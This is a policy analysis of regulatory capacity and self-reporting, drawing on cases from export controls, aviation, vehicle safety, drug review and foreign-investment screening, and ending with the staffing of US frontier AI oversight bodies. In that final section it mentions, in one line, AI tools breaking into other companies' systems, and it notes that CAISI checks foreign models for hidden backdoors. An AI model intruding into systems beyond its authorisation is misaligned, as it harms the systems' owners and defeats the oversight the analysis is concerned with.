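A company that expected a fine like Exyte's, and cared only about the fine, would disclose only if it thought its chance of being caught was more than about one in four. The thresholds would be higher if BIS sought less than the maximum from silent companies, and lower for a company that feared prosecution or losing its export privileges. Most disclosures lead to no fine, so the average company can also expect to do much better by disclosing than these three did. Troutman Pepper Locke notes that fines after disclosure tend to involve chips, Russia or companies on the Entity List. BIS most needs information about these cases. The firm also warns that companies may deal with violations internally if BIS becomes more aggressive.

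BIS has changed both sides of the inequality. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024), it made deliberately hiding a significant violation grounds for a higher penalty, which raises *F*. It also removed the caps on fines in less serious cases. Under the old caps, a company that disclosed such a violation worth $100 million would have paid at most $125,000, which BIS considered too low to deter anyone. But removing the caps also raises *r*, so companies must fear detection more before they come forward.

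It is hard to tell how companies responded. BIS introduced the fast track for minor cases in June 2022, and by the following April it had seen no material change in the number of disclosures, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Axelrod Clarifies Self-Disclosure Policy*. Disclosures of serious violations rose 80% in the year when the bureau announced that it would penalize nondisclosure more heavily. That fits the model, but the restrictions on trade with Russia had also added many rules that companies could violate.

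The higher penalty for not reporting a violation also has a loophole. It applies only to a company that finds a violation and decides not to report it, so a company that never audits its exports avoids it. BIS can close this loophole only by finding violations itself.

### Who pays the auditor

Regulators short of inspectors often let companies hire private auditors instead. Gujarat, the Indian state where extra random inspections did little to reduce pollution, used this system for its industrial plants. Each plant chose and paid the auditor that measured its emissions and sent the results to the state regulator.

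Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, which they published in 2013. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, it changed the auditors' incentives in several ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A common pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so they did not depend on the plant for their income.
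- Independent technicians measured a random sample of the same emissions again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the technicians'.

Under the old system, many of the readings auditors reported were just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a type of air pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new rules, so the difference did not come from hiring more honest firms.

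The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked severe penalties if their pollution was measured accurately. Better information helped because the regulator was willing to act on it.

The experiment changed the assignment, the payment and the re-checks together, so it cannot fully separate their effects. It also involved a simple quantity that a second technician could measure with the same instrument. Re-checking a judgement about whether a complicated design is safe takes similar expertise, which a short-staffed regulator may lack.

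### Delegating aircraft certification to Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has relied on manufacturers' engineers for decades. Since 2009, Boeing has had a formal arrangement under which employees it pays check parts of a design and sign for the FAA. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told the Senate in March 2019 that doing all this work inside the agency would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

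Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a wrong reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessment of the software until after the first crash.

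The inspector general also found that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing early in the project and 79 of 91 by November 2016. An FAA office of about 45 people supervised some 1,500 Boeing employees with delegated duties, or roughly one FAA employee for every 33 at Boeing.

An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays sufficiently involved. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. Boeing's employees also faced a conflict of interest. In a 2016 internal survey obtained by the House Transportation Committee, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

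Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and assign FAA advisers to these employees. It must also review a manufacturer's main safety assumptions before delegating decisions about critical design features. The act bars managers from interfering with the employees who act for the FAA. These duties correct some of the weaknesses that investigators found, but to carry them out the FAA needs engineers with the expertise to question a manufacturer.

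The FAA's direct oversight of Boeing was also weak. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an almost new 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had left out the bolts that held it in place. Michael Whitaker, then head of the FAA, said the agency had been "too hands-off" and had relied too much on paperwork audits. He planned to raise the number of inspectors at Boeing and its main fuselage supplier from 24 to 55. In 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, blamed Boeing and also found the FAA's oversight ineffective.

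In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague with delegated FAA authority to approve an aircraft that the colleague believed did not comply, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. Later that month the agency let Boeing resume issuing some final safety certificates for the 737 MAX and the 787. FAA inspectors and Boeing's employees were to issue the certificates in alternate weeks, which gave the agency its own regular inspections to compare with Boeing's and freed inspectors to watch production more closely.

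### Crash reports for automated driving

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the agency looks for defects afterwards. In June 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and the more common driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot. The order covers crashes in which the system was in use within the 30 seconds before impact.

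The reports gave NHTSA information it could not easily have collected itself. In June 2022, after almost a year of reporting, it published data on 392 crashes involving driver assistance, of which Tesla had reported 273. The count is weak evidence that Tesla's cars were more dangerous, because they send crash data to the company automatically, while some other manufacturers learn of a crash only when a customer complains. The order also did not require companies to report miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

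When NHTSA closed an investigation into Autopilot in April 2024, it explained that Tesla itself knew about only some crashes because it mainly received data from those that set off airbags or similar devices. Airbags deploy in about 18% of the crashes that police report. The agency had reviewed 956 crashes using complaints and police records as well as Tesla's data. Tesla recalled two million cars during the investigation.

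In October 2023 a car driven by a person struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, the most important fact. California's motor vehicle department heard about it from another agency, obtained the full video and suspended Cruise's permits. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and it later agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report.

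NHTSA has kept using the system with fewer people. Reuters reported in 2025 that departures would reduce the agency's staff from 772 to 555, and the Financial Times reported that earlier dismissals had fallen heavily on its small office for vehicle automation. In June 2025 the agency eased the order, giving companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes, and stopped requiring reports of some minor ones. Two months later it opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of the company's reports had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection.

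The order also misses dangerous driving that does not end in a crash. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, after the media published a video of one of its cars driving around a stopped school bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, then used cameras on its buses to find at least 19 similar violations, and Waymo recalled its software in December. By contrast, when a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the company contacted NHTSA the same day, and the agency opened an investigation within a week.

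### When self-reporting saves staff and when it hides a shortage

Self-reporting reduces the staff needed when the regulator has another way to find out what happened. Car crashes leave police reports, injured people and video, so a company that hides one risks getting caught. The only evidence of an illegal export may be a false customs form and a cooperative buyer. BIS therefore needs more investigators than NHTSA does to make the same kind of reporting rule work.

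The regulator also has to check some of the reports. If BIS re-examined a random fifth of 180 disclosures at 40 hours each, the work would take 1,440 hours a year, a little less than one full-time employee's work. With the 1,800 hours of ordinary processing, the scheme would need about two people. The re-checks would catch companies that understate a violation, but only investigations can find companies that never report.

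A regulator needs more expertise when it delegates, because a supervisor has to understand a design well enough to notice when a question hasn't been asked. An agency can reasonably delegate routine tests on a familiar design and keep new or critical features for its own engineers. It should also keep enough engineers to take back a task if a company abuses its trust. When the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue final certificates, FAA inspectors had to issue them.

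A staff shortage is easiest to miss when an agency presents the number of reports it receives as a measure of its oversight. A regulator can receive thousands of reports with almost no staff, and a fall in disclosures may mean that companies are complying better or that they are less afraid of being caught. Legislators can judge oversight more easily if the agency also publishes how many reports its staff verified, how often they found errors, and how many violations it first learned about from other sources. The same figures would be useful for judging new requirements that AI developers report incidents. If the regulator learns of most serious cases from journalists or whistleblowers, it needs its own investigators because companies are not reporting enough.

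## How regulators have closed the gap

Self-reporting can only partly close a capacity gap, because someone has to read and check what companies report. Regulators that closed more of the gap mostly found a steady source of money for more staff, often the companies they oversee. Others cut the number of cases that reach an official, or used software for some of the work.

### Drug companies pay for reviews

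The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether new medicines may go on sale. Before 1992 it was short of reviewers, and new drugs often reached patients in Europe long before patients in the US. Congress then passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which charges drug companies "user fees" to fund the agency's work. According to BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, companies accepted the fees on condition that they were reasonable, that the money went only to drug reviews, and that the FDA committed to target times for reviews. The law expires every five years, and Congress has renewed it six times.

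The FDA's listed fee for one application was $100,000 in 1993 (Olson, *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?*) and about $4.7 million by fiscal 2026 for a drug with new clinical data. Companies also paid yearly fees for their factories and products. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002) found that fees covered 7% of spending on reviews in 1993 and nearly half in 2001.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
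| Staff reviewing new drugs (FTEs) | 1,277 (1992) | 2,346 (2000) |
| All other FDA staff (FTEs) | 7,736 (1992) | 6,571 (2000) |
| Median approval time, standard drugs | 27 months (1993) | 14 months (2001) |
| Median approval time, priority drugs | 21 months (1993) | 6 months (2001) |

Priority drugs are those the FDA expects to be much better than existing treatments. The agency's white paper, *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*, shows a smaller improvement. In its figures, the median fell from 22.1 months in 1993 to 13.8 in 2003 for standard drugs, and from 13.2 to 6.4 for priority drugs. They include biological products such as vaccines, which GAO counted separately.

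Extra staff probably explain much of the gain. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and Smith, 2003) analysed 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000. Reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff, and the amount of funding seemed to matter much more than its source. The sample starts 15 years before the fees, so it also covers taxpayer-funded changes in staffing.

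The estimate cannot hold for all 1,069 reviewers the FDA added by 2000, because at that rate they would have cut approval times by 35 months, more than a standard approval took in 1993. Each new reviewer presumably saved less time as the queue shortened, which the queueing formula predicts.

The targets measured how quickly the FDA finished a review, and a review could end with a letter asking the company for more evidence. From 1998 to 2001 the FDA met its targets, but the share of standard applications it approved in the first round fell from 54% to 37%, and the median approval time for standard drugs with entirely new ingredients rose from about 13 months to 20.

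Renewing the law also added work, because from 1997 the FDA had to meet companies on a fixed timetable while they were still developing a drug. Reviewers told GAO that a comprehensive meeting took 125 to 545 staff hours, and the agency scheduled 1,361 meetings of all kinds in fiscal 2001. If half were comprehensive, those meetings took up the time of 53 to 232 full-time employees. Meanwhile, companies submitted fewer applications than expected, and fee income from 1998 to 2002 fell $57 million short of the forecast.

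#### Whether deadlines and industry money weakened scrutiny

Critics of the law worry that reviewers under time pressure approve drugs they would otherwise have questioned. The strongest evidence for this comes from later work by Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who led the staffing study. Drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline were two to seven times more likely to receive a "black box" warning, its most serious label, as Harvard Magazine reported. The researchers found that these drugs had not looked riskier from the start.

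Safety withdrawals are weaker evidence. GAO found that companies withdrew 1.56% of the drugs approved from 1993 to 1996 and 5.34% of those approved from 1997 to 2000. But the rate rose only from 3.10% in the eight years before the law to 3.47% in the eight years after. The FDA fairly replied that the four-year figures depended on a handful of withdrawals.

Delay also harms patients. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, a study by economists, estimated that faster access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew led to the loss of at most about 56,000. The estimate of harm leaves out drugs that stayed on sale with serious warnings, so the comparison favours speed somewhat.

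There is less evidence that industry money buys leniency. Large companies get faster approvals, but *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) traces the advantage mainly to the FDA's familiarity with frequent applicants and preference for the first drugs to treat a disease. This evidence suggests that the deadlines did more damage than the fees. A legislature could adopt fees without strict deadlines, although companies may not agree to pay on those terms.

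#### What the fees cost the rest of the agency

Between 1992 and 2000, the FDA's drug review programme gained 1,069 full-time-equivalent staff while the rest of the agency lost 1,165, leaving slightly fewer staff overall. To stop drug-review fees from replacing taxpayers' money, Congress let the FDA collect them only if it also spent a minimum amount of its ordinary budget on drug reviews. Officials could not calculate that spending exactly until the year was over, so they spent more than the minimum to be safe. Congress also did not fund about $250 million in pay rises between 1994 and 2001, so the agency took the money from its other programmes. The fees protected drug review but shifted the cuts to other duties, and inspections of medical device factories fell.

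### A fee for supervising large platforms

The European Commission charges companies for supervising them under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Each year, it bills the providers of services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU for the estimated cost of the following year's supervision. The law caps each provider's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide profit (Euronews, 2025). A company that makes a loss therefore pays nothing, which Meta criticised when it challenged the fee in court.

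The fees charged to the largest online platforms for EU supervision rose from €45 million for 2024 to €58 million for 2025, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *Largest online platforms charged EUR58 million for EU digital rules supervision*. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) gives €54.8 million for 2026. The 2025 fees paid for about 138 full-time equivalent staff. Two-thirds were contract agents, who cost about half as much as officials.

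A fee can guarantee funding without speeding up hiring. The Commission recruited 80 people for its work under the act in 2025, but later in the year than it had planned. It spent only €42.6 million of the €58.2 million and will take the €15.7 million surplus into account when it estimates its costs for 2027.

By the end of 2025 the Commission had opened 19 formal proceedings and imposed its first fine, €120 million on X, two years after it began investigating the company. Providers paid all of that year's fees on time, but they also sued, and eleven cases were pending in March 2026. SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission's decisions setting supervisory fees* (2025) reported that the EU's General Court had already annulled the first fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the court found that the Commission had set its method for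 counting users in the individual fee decisions, when the law requires a delegated act, a formal kind of secondary legislation. The Commission has no plans for a similar fee under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee*.

BIS could not copy either model unless Congress changed the law, which bars BIS from charging for licence applications. A fee of $1,000 on each of about 30,500 applications would raise $30.5 million a year. At about $500,000 a position, the figure BIS gave for its new tariff analysts, that would pay for about 61 people, while the unit that reviews licences has 218 positions. A fee would also give exporters a reason to decide they did not need a licence.

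### Funding staff in the same law as the mandate

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments in American companies for security risks. Its cases rose by 55% between 2011 and 2016 while its staff grew by 11%, according to GAO's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2018). Officials still reviewed every deal that companies filed, but filing is usually voluntary, and they had less time to look for deals that nobody had filed.

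Congress quoted GAO's warning about staffing in *The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018*. The act extended reviews to more kinds of investment. It also gave the committee's members special hiring powers, allowed filing fees of up to $300,000 per deal, and set up a fund for them. The Treasury expects $21 million a year from the fees. It keeps $16 million, and the rest goes to the other members.

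| Year | Cases | Treasury staff working on CFIUS |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 172 | 18 |
| 2023 | 342 | 88 |
| 2024 | 325 | 114 |
| 2025 | about 350 | 123 |

The 2016 staff figure counts people who spent at least half their time on the committee, and the later ones are full-time equivalents for the fiscal year. They come from successive editions of the U.S. Treasury's budget document *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*, the latest of which shows funding for 138 full-time equivalents in 2026. Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report* gives the cases for 2023 and 2024. Cases since the reform include short filings that take less work than the full notices of 2016, so the workload per person at the Treasury has fallen even further than the table shows.

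The committee got better at finding unfiled deals, the duty that had suffered most before the reform. In 2025 it identified thousands of deals that companies might have needed to file, examined 90, and opened formal inquiries into 62, according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026). It asked for a filing in nine cases.

The Treasury reports that CFIUS met its legal deadlines in every case in 2023 and 2024, but this record is less impressive because companies can restart the clock by withdrawing a filing and submitting it again. Of the deals filed in 2025, companies withdrew 58 during the second stage of review and refiled 51 of them. The share of deals cleared in the first stage is a more useful figure, and CFIUS reports that it was 67% in 2025, not counting the days lost to government shutdowns.

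Staffing has not kept up with the monitoring that follows a decision. When a deal raises concerns, CFIUS may approve it under an agreement that sets conditions, such as keeping the foreign owner away from certain data, and officials must then check that the company complies. *Foreign Investment in the U.S.*, a 2024 GAO audit, found that each Defense Department case officer was responsible for about 27 agreements, against a target of 15. The Treasury thought officials should generally visit each company every year, but for many agreements it visited only about every three years. CFIUS agencies made 79 site visits in 2024 and 40 in 2025, when they had 234 agreements to monitor. The shutdown probably accounts for part of the drop.

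The Treasury set out to double its monitoring staff without first working out how many people it needed. Congress paid for more staff but did not get the workforce planning that GAO had asked for.

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, started hiring before the Online Safety Act became law. The government chose it in 2020 to enforce rules against illegal and harmful online content, and let it use income from radio-spectrum licences to prepare. By March 2023 it had about 350 people working on online safety, according to the National Audit Office. The Act passed that October, and by 2024–25 the online safety staff had grown to about 460. The audit office expected the preparations to cost £169 million by March 2025. From 2026–27, fees from companies with worldwide revenue of at least £250 million replace the licence income.

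Ofcom had to consult on detailed codes before the first duties on platforms could take effect in March 2025, and by then it had staff to enforce them. The EPA's chemicals office had no such lead time. Ofcom opened its first investigation within weeks and had issued several fines by December 2025, the largest of them £1 million, against a company that runs pornography sites. But its 460 people are responsible for more than 100,000 services, so it will never investigate most of them.

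### Giving officials fewer cases

A legislature can also narrow the mandate. In 1997 Congress exempted most of the lowest-risk medical devices from FDA review before sale. Manufacturers' premarket notifications fell from about 5,000 that year to about 4,200 in 2000, partly because of the exemptions. The FDA could then concentrate on riskier products. But GAO noted in 2002 that the agency did not routinely inspect makers of lower-risk devices, so some products went on sale without a review and with little chance of a later inspection.

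Fast lanes keep every case in scope but spend less time on the easy ones. Since the 2018 reform, companies can send CFIUS a short declaration and get an answer within 30 days. If officials cannot clear the deal on that basis, they can ask for a full notice and start again. Let *d* be the staff time for a declaration as a share of the time for a full notice, and *q* the share of declarations that officials clear. If every other deal comes back as a full notice, the average work per deal is

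$$d + (1 - q)$$

so the fast lane saves time only when *q* is greater than *d*. Suppose a declaration takes 40% as long as a notice. In 2024 CFIUS cleared 91 of 116 declarations, and the average deal would have taken 62% of the work of a full notice. In 2025 it cleared 92 of 140, which raises the figure to 74%. Companies used the lane more, but for deals that did not belong in it. HSF Kramer suggests that officials may have become more selective, or that the shutdown left them too little time.

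The Treasury has also started a pilot that lets known investors, mainly from allied countries, submit their background information before they have a deal to file, so that officials do not have to collect it again each time. This saves work only if the same investors file repeatedly, and HSF Kramer considers the benefits uncertain.

Attaching conditions to fewer deals would reduce the monitoring work. CFIUS attached agreements to 15 of the notices filed in 2025, about 7%, and the administration wants such agreements to be short and specific. If the committee made 15 a year and each lasted ten years, it would have 150 active agreements in the long run, by Little's law, instead of 234. At the same staffing, each Defense Department officer would monitor about 17 agreements instead of 27. But the committee would have to accept more risk or block more deals.

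Ranking cases by risk can help without any change in the law. A 2023 study by Matthew Johnson, David Levine and Michael Toffel examined workplace safety inspections that the US government had assigned partly at random. On average, each inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over five years. With the same number of inspectors, the agency could have prevented about twice as many by inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries. This approach requires good data on past harm, which is easier to get for workplace injuries, because employers must record them, than for smuggling.

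### What regulators use AI for

Regulators have published more about how they use AI than about how much time it saves. In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff Elsa, a language-model assistant that summarises side-effect reports, compares drug labels and helps choose factories to inspect. In its announcements, the agency quoted a reviewer who had finished work in minutes that used to take days. CNN reported the following month that some employees had seen Elsa invent studies. Newer models may be more reliable, but a reviewer who has to check every reference saves much less time than the agency implied.

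Ofcom described more than a dozen AI trials in 2025, including one that summarised responses to consultations. The US tax authority said in 2023 that it had used AI to help select 75 of the country's largest partnerships for audit.

Software that looks for violations creates work for the people who check its alerts. Suppose a customs system screens a million shipments, of which 1,000 are illegal. It catches 90% of the illegal ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Officials receive 10,890 alerts, but only 900 of them, or 8%, involve illegal shipments. At two hours each, the checks take nearly 14 full-time employees for a year.

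Skipping the checks can do serious harm. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk model that included nationality as a factor. The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

Many delays occur after the paperwork is ready, while officials are deciding. CFIUS can impose a penalty only if all its members agree, and GAO found that the lack of an agreed procedure delayed action. Requests to end outdated agreements typically took many months for similar reasons. At BIS, an AI system that halved the time officers spent on each file would only lengthen the queue for the under secretary's approval.

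A regulator could let software approve routine cases and have officials re-examine a random sample, as in the Gujarat audits. As with other kinds of delegation, the regulator would need people who can notice mistakes and leaders willing to give up the final say.

### Whether enforcement agents pay for themselves

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that new enforcement agents would pay for themselves, telling Congress in April 2026 that agents bring in "between 3 and 10 times their cost in fines annually", according to Sheppard Mullin. Roll Call reported that BIS wanted nearly $152 million for 290 agents and 23 support staff, or about $485,000 per person. To meet Lutnick's range, the agents would have to bring in between $456 million and $1.5 billion in fines a year.

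BIS's past penalties can be divided by its roughly 150 criminal investigators.

| Penalties | Total | Per investigator | Multiple of $485,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $16 million | $107,000 | 0.2 |
| 2025 | $324 million | $2.2 million | 4.4 |
| 2025 without Cadence | about $111 million | $740,000 | 1.5 |

Lutnick's claim is true for 2025 but far off for 2024, and most of the difference comes from one company. Similarly, Applied Materials accounted for nearly all of the $258 million in civil penalties that Sheppard Mullin counted in the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026.

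These figures are also averages, but Congress needs to know what the next 290 agents would add. The existing agents presumably took the most valuable cases first. New agents will bring in little for several years, because large cases take that long. Congress will still have to appropriate money for their salaries, since civil fines go to the US Treasury, not to BIS.

If Congress judged agents by the fines they bring in, BIS would have a reason to pursue large American companies, which are the easiest to fine, over a network of shell companies in Hong Kong that may do more damage and pay nothing. Agents would get no credit for stopping a shipment at the port, and little for a prison sentence. The bureau might also become less generous to companies that report their own violations, since every reduced fine would lower the total it collects.

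Such incentives have changed how American police departments behave. Katherine Baicker and Mireille Jacobson found in 2007 that police made more drug arrests where they could keep more of the property they seized. Local governments then cut police budgets to recover part of the money, so the departments gained less than the law intended.

Fines are also a poor measure of success because effective enforcement reduces them. If 290 new agents persuaded most exporters to obey the rules, penalties would fall, and by Lutnick's measure the agents would no longer be worth their salaries.

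## What frontier AI oversight bodies must do and what staff they have

Fines could not fund most of the bodies that oversee frontier AI, because few of them can impose fines. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test models that developers choose to share with them. The EU AI Office can demand documents, fine a developer and order a model off the market. California's law requires developers to report to state offices, and New York's will from January 2027. BIS began overseeing frontier AI in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

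### CAISI: many tasks and no authority

The Commerce Department founded CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, a centre inside its standards agency, NIST. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and directed it towards national security and foreign competition. By October 2026 its name had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. Most documents still call it CAISI.

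CAISI has a long list of official tasks for a small office, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It arranges voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It looks for security flaws and hidden backdoors in foreign models and tracks how American AI compares with its rivals. It also helps write voluntary standards, develops test methods with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies, and opposes "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

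The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI more tasks, which the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, sorted into four groups: bringing AI experts into government, developing tests and standards, monitoring new models, and sharing the findings with industry and other countries. The smaller tasks include hackathons, joint research with the Pentagon's research agency, and helping to set up a centre through which banks and utilities would warn each other about AI-enabled attacks.

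Testing a model takes much more work than running a benchmark. Scores depend heavily on the software and tools around the model, so evaluators have to try many setups to find the best it can do. They also read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem, guessed the answer or failed because the question was faulty.

No law requires CAISI to do any of this, and IFP notes that the plan says what agencies "should" do, not what they "shall" do. Developers have no legal duty to take part either. By May 2026 CAISI had signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That month the Commerce Department removed the description of these agreements from its website without explanation, according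 to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* in Transformer, an AI policy publication. Transformer also notes that neither the rest of the government nor the developers have to act on what CAISI finds.

#### Money and staff

CAISI had about $15 million in fiscal 2026. Congress appropriated "up to" $10 million for it, while guaranteeing "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research, according to the passage of the budget agreement quoted by Federal Budget IQ. CAISI's other $5 million is half of a two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal IT projects.

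The loan covered fiscal 2025 and 2026, so it ended on 30 September 2026. Congress has not yet passed a 2027 budget. Unless some of the loan is left over, the stopgap law leaves CAISI with about $10 million a year, a third less than before. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, gives the same figure.

The administration asked for $27 million for CAISI for 2027, with $11 million to continue existing work and $16 million for faster tests of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. IFP considers even this far too little for the full list of tasks. CAISI would also be growing while NIST, its parent agency, shrinks. NIST (2026) put the request for its laboratory programmes at $729.2 million, 14% below 2026, including an extra $17 million for AI. The House version of the budget gives the laboratories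 slightly less.

A separate bill would give CAISI a legal basis for the first time. The House Science Committee approved it on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reports that a House rule kept lawmakers from authorising more than $20 million a year, which is less than the administration requested. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

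Public information about CAISI's headcount is indirect. In July 2026 Transformer wrote that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff. UK AISI had about 250 people in August 2025, which would put CAISI at no more than about 80. The budget suggests a lower number. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate $15 million pays for 43 people and $10 million for 29, with nothing left for computing. CAISI could have more staff if other agencies lend them or if many of its employees cost less, but it has lost people in 2026.

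#### Leadership and published results

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Axios' *Scoop* quoted a Commerce official as saying that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. In November the post was still vacant, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was also running CAISI.

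In June the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while it carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which drew on The Wall Street Journal. NIST's list of CAISI publications still shows three later assessments. Two cover models from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the third, written with UK AISI, covers a model that the House Democrat Ro Khanna (2026) identified in an August letter to Lutnick as Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. CAISI has also published guidance on preparing for incidents, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks is open for comment until February 2027.

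All three assessments concern Chinese models, and the public cannot see what CAISI finds in American ones. The assessments of Chinese models have also become narrower. The Action Plan tells CAISI to study whether these models repeat Communist Party positions, and to publish the results where appropriate, but Khanna cites reports that it no longer does so. CAISI still has staff to write the assessments that continue, so the gaps probably reflect its instructions more than a shortage of people.

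### Who tests models under the June 2026 order

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the most sensitive testing to other agencies. Senator Ted Budd (2026) summarised the division of work in a letter to two White House officials. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) are to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. They also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when to share results with developers and researchers.

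Budd, a Republican, supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI keep testing and, where possible, publishing its results. He argued that published tests help other researchers and help American companies avoid unsafe Chinese models.

Under Trump's AI order, developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, but they do not have to. The order does not let the government approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). If the testers need 40 days, the developer can still release the model on day 31, so a shortage of testers would not show up as a delayed launch. The old American law on new chemicals hid a shortage of reviewers in the same way.

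CISA, one of the three agencies, has lost nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of its workforce, since Trump took office, according to The Record's *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*. The figure does not show how many could have tested AI models, but the new task came after the cuts.

The Trump administration settled the details of the voluntary cybersecurity tests in early August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Officials did not say how they would measure the models or report the results. The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). That month, Trump asked the leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a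 voluntary safety pact. The administration has not explained how it will check that they comply.

CAISI still has a role in the framework, but outsiders cannot tell how large. In the spring, Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to manage the centre jointly. In October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to the same two men, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with Commerce.

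Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might change or suppress findings to suit the AI industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Moving three senior people out of an office of a few dozen leaves fewer staff to run the tests, unless CAISI replaces them.

The federal government itself secretly tests the hacking ability of models that developers submit. For most other risks, it relies on CAISI's voluntary tests and developers' own safety reports. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the government should ask for verifiable evidence of AI's high-stakes results rather than take them on faith.

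### BIS and the withdrawal of two models

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from offering Mythos and Fable, its two strongest models. BIS, which runs those controls, is therefore the only federal body that has forced a developer to take a frontier model off the market, a task it was never set up to do. Export controls govern transfers to other countries and to foreign nationals, but a company that serves customers worldwide over the internet may find it easier to switch a model off for everyone than to identify the users it can still serve.

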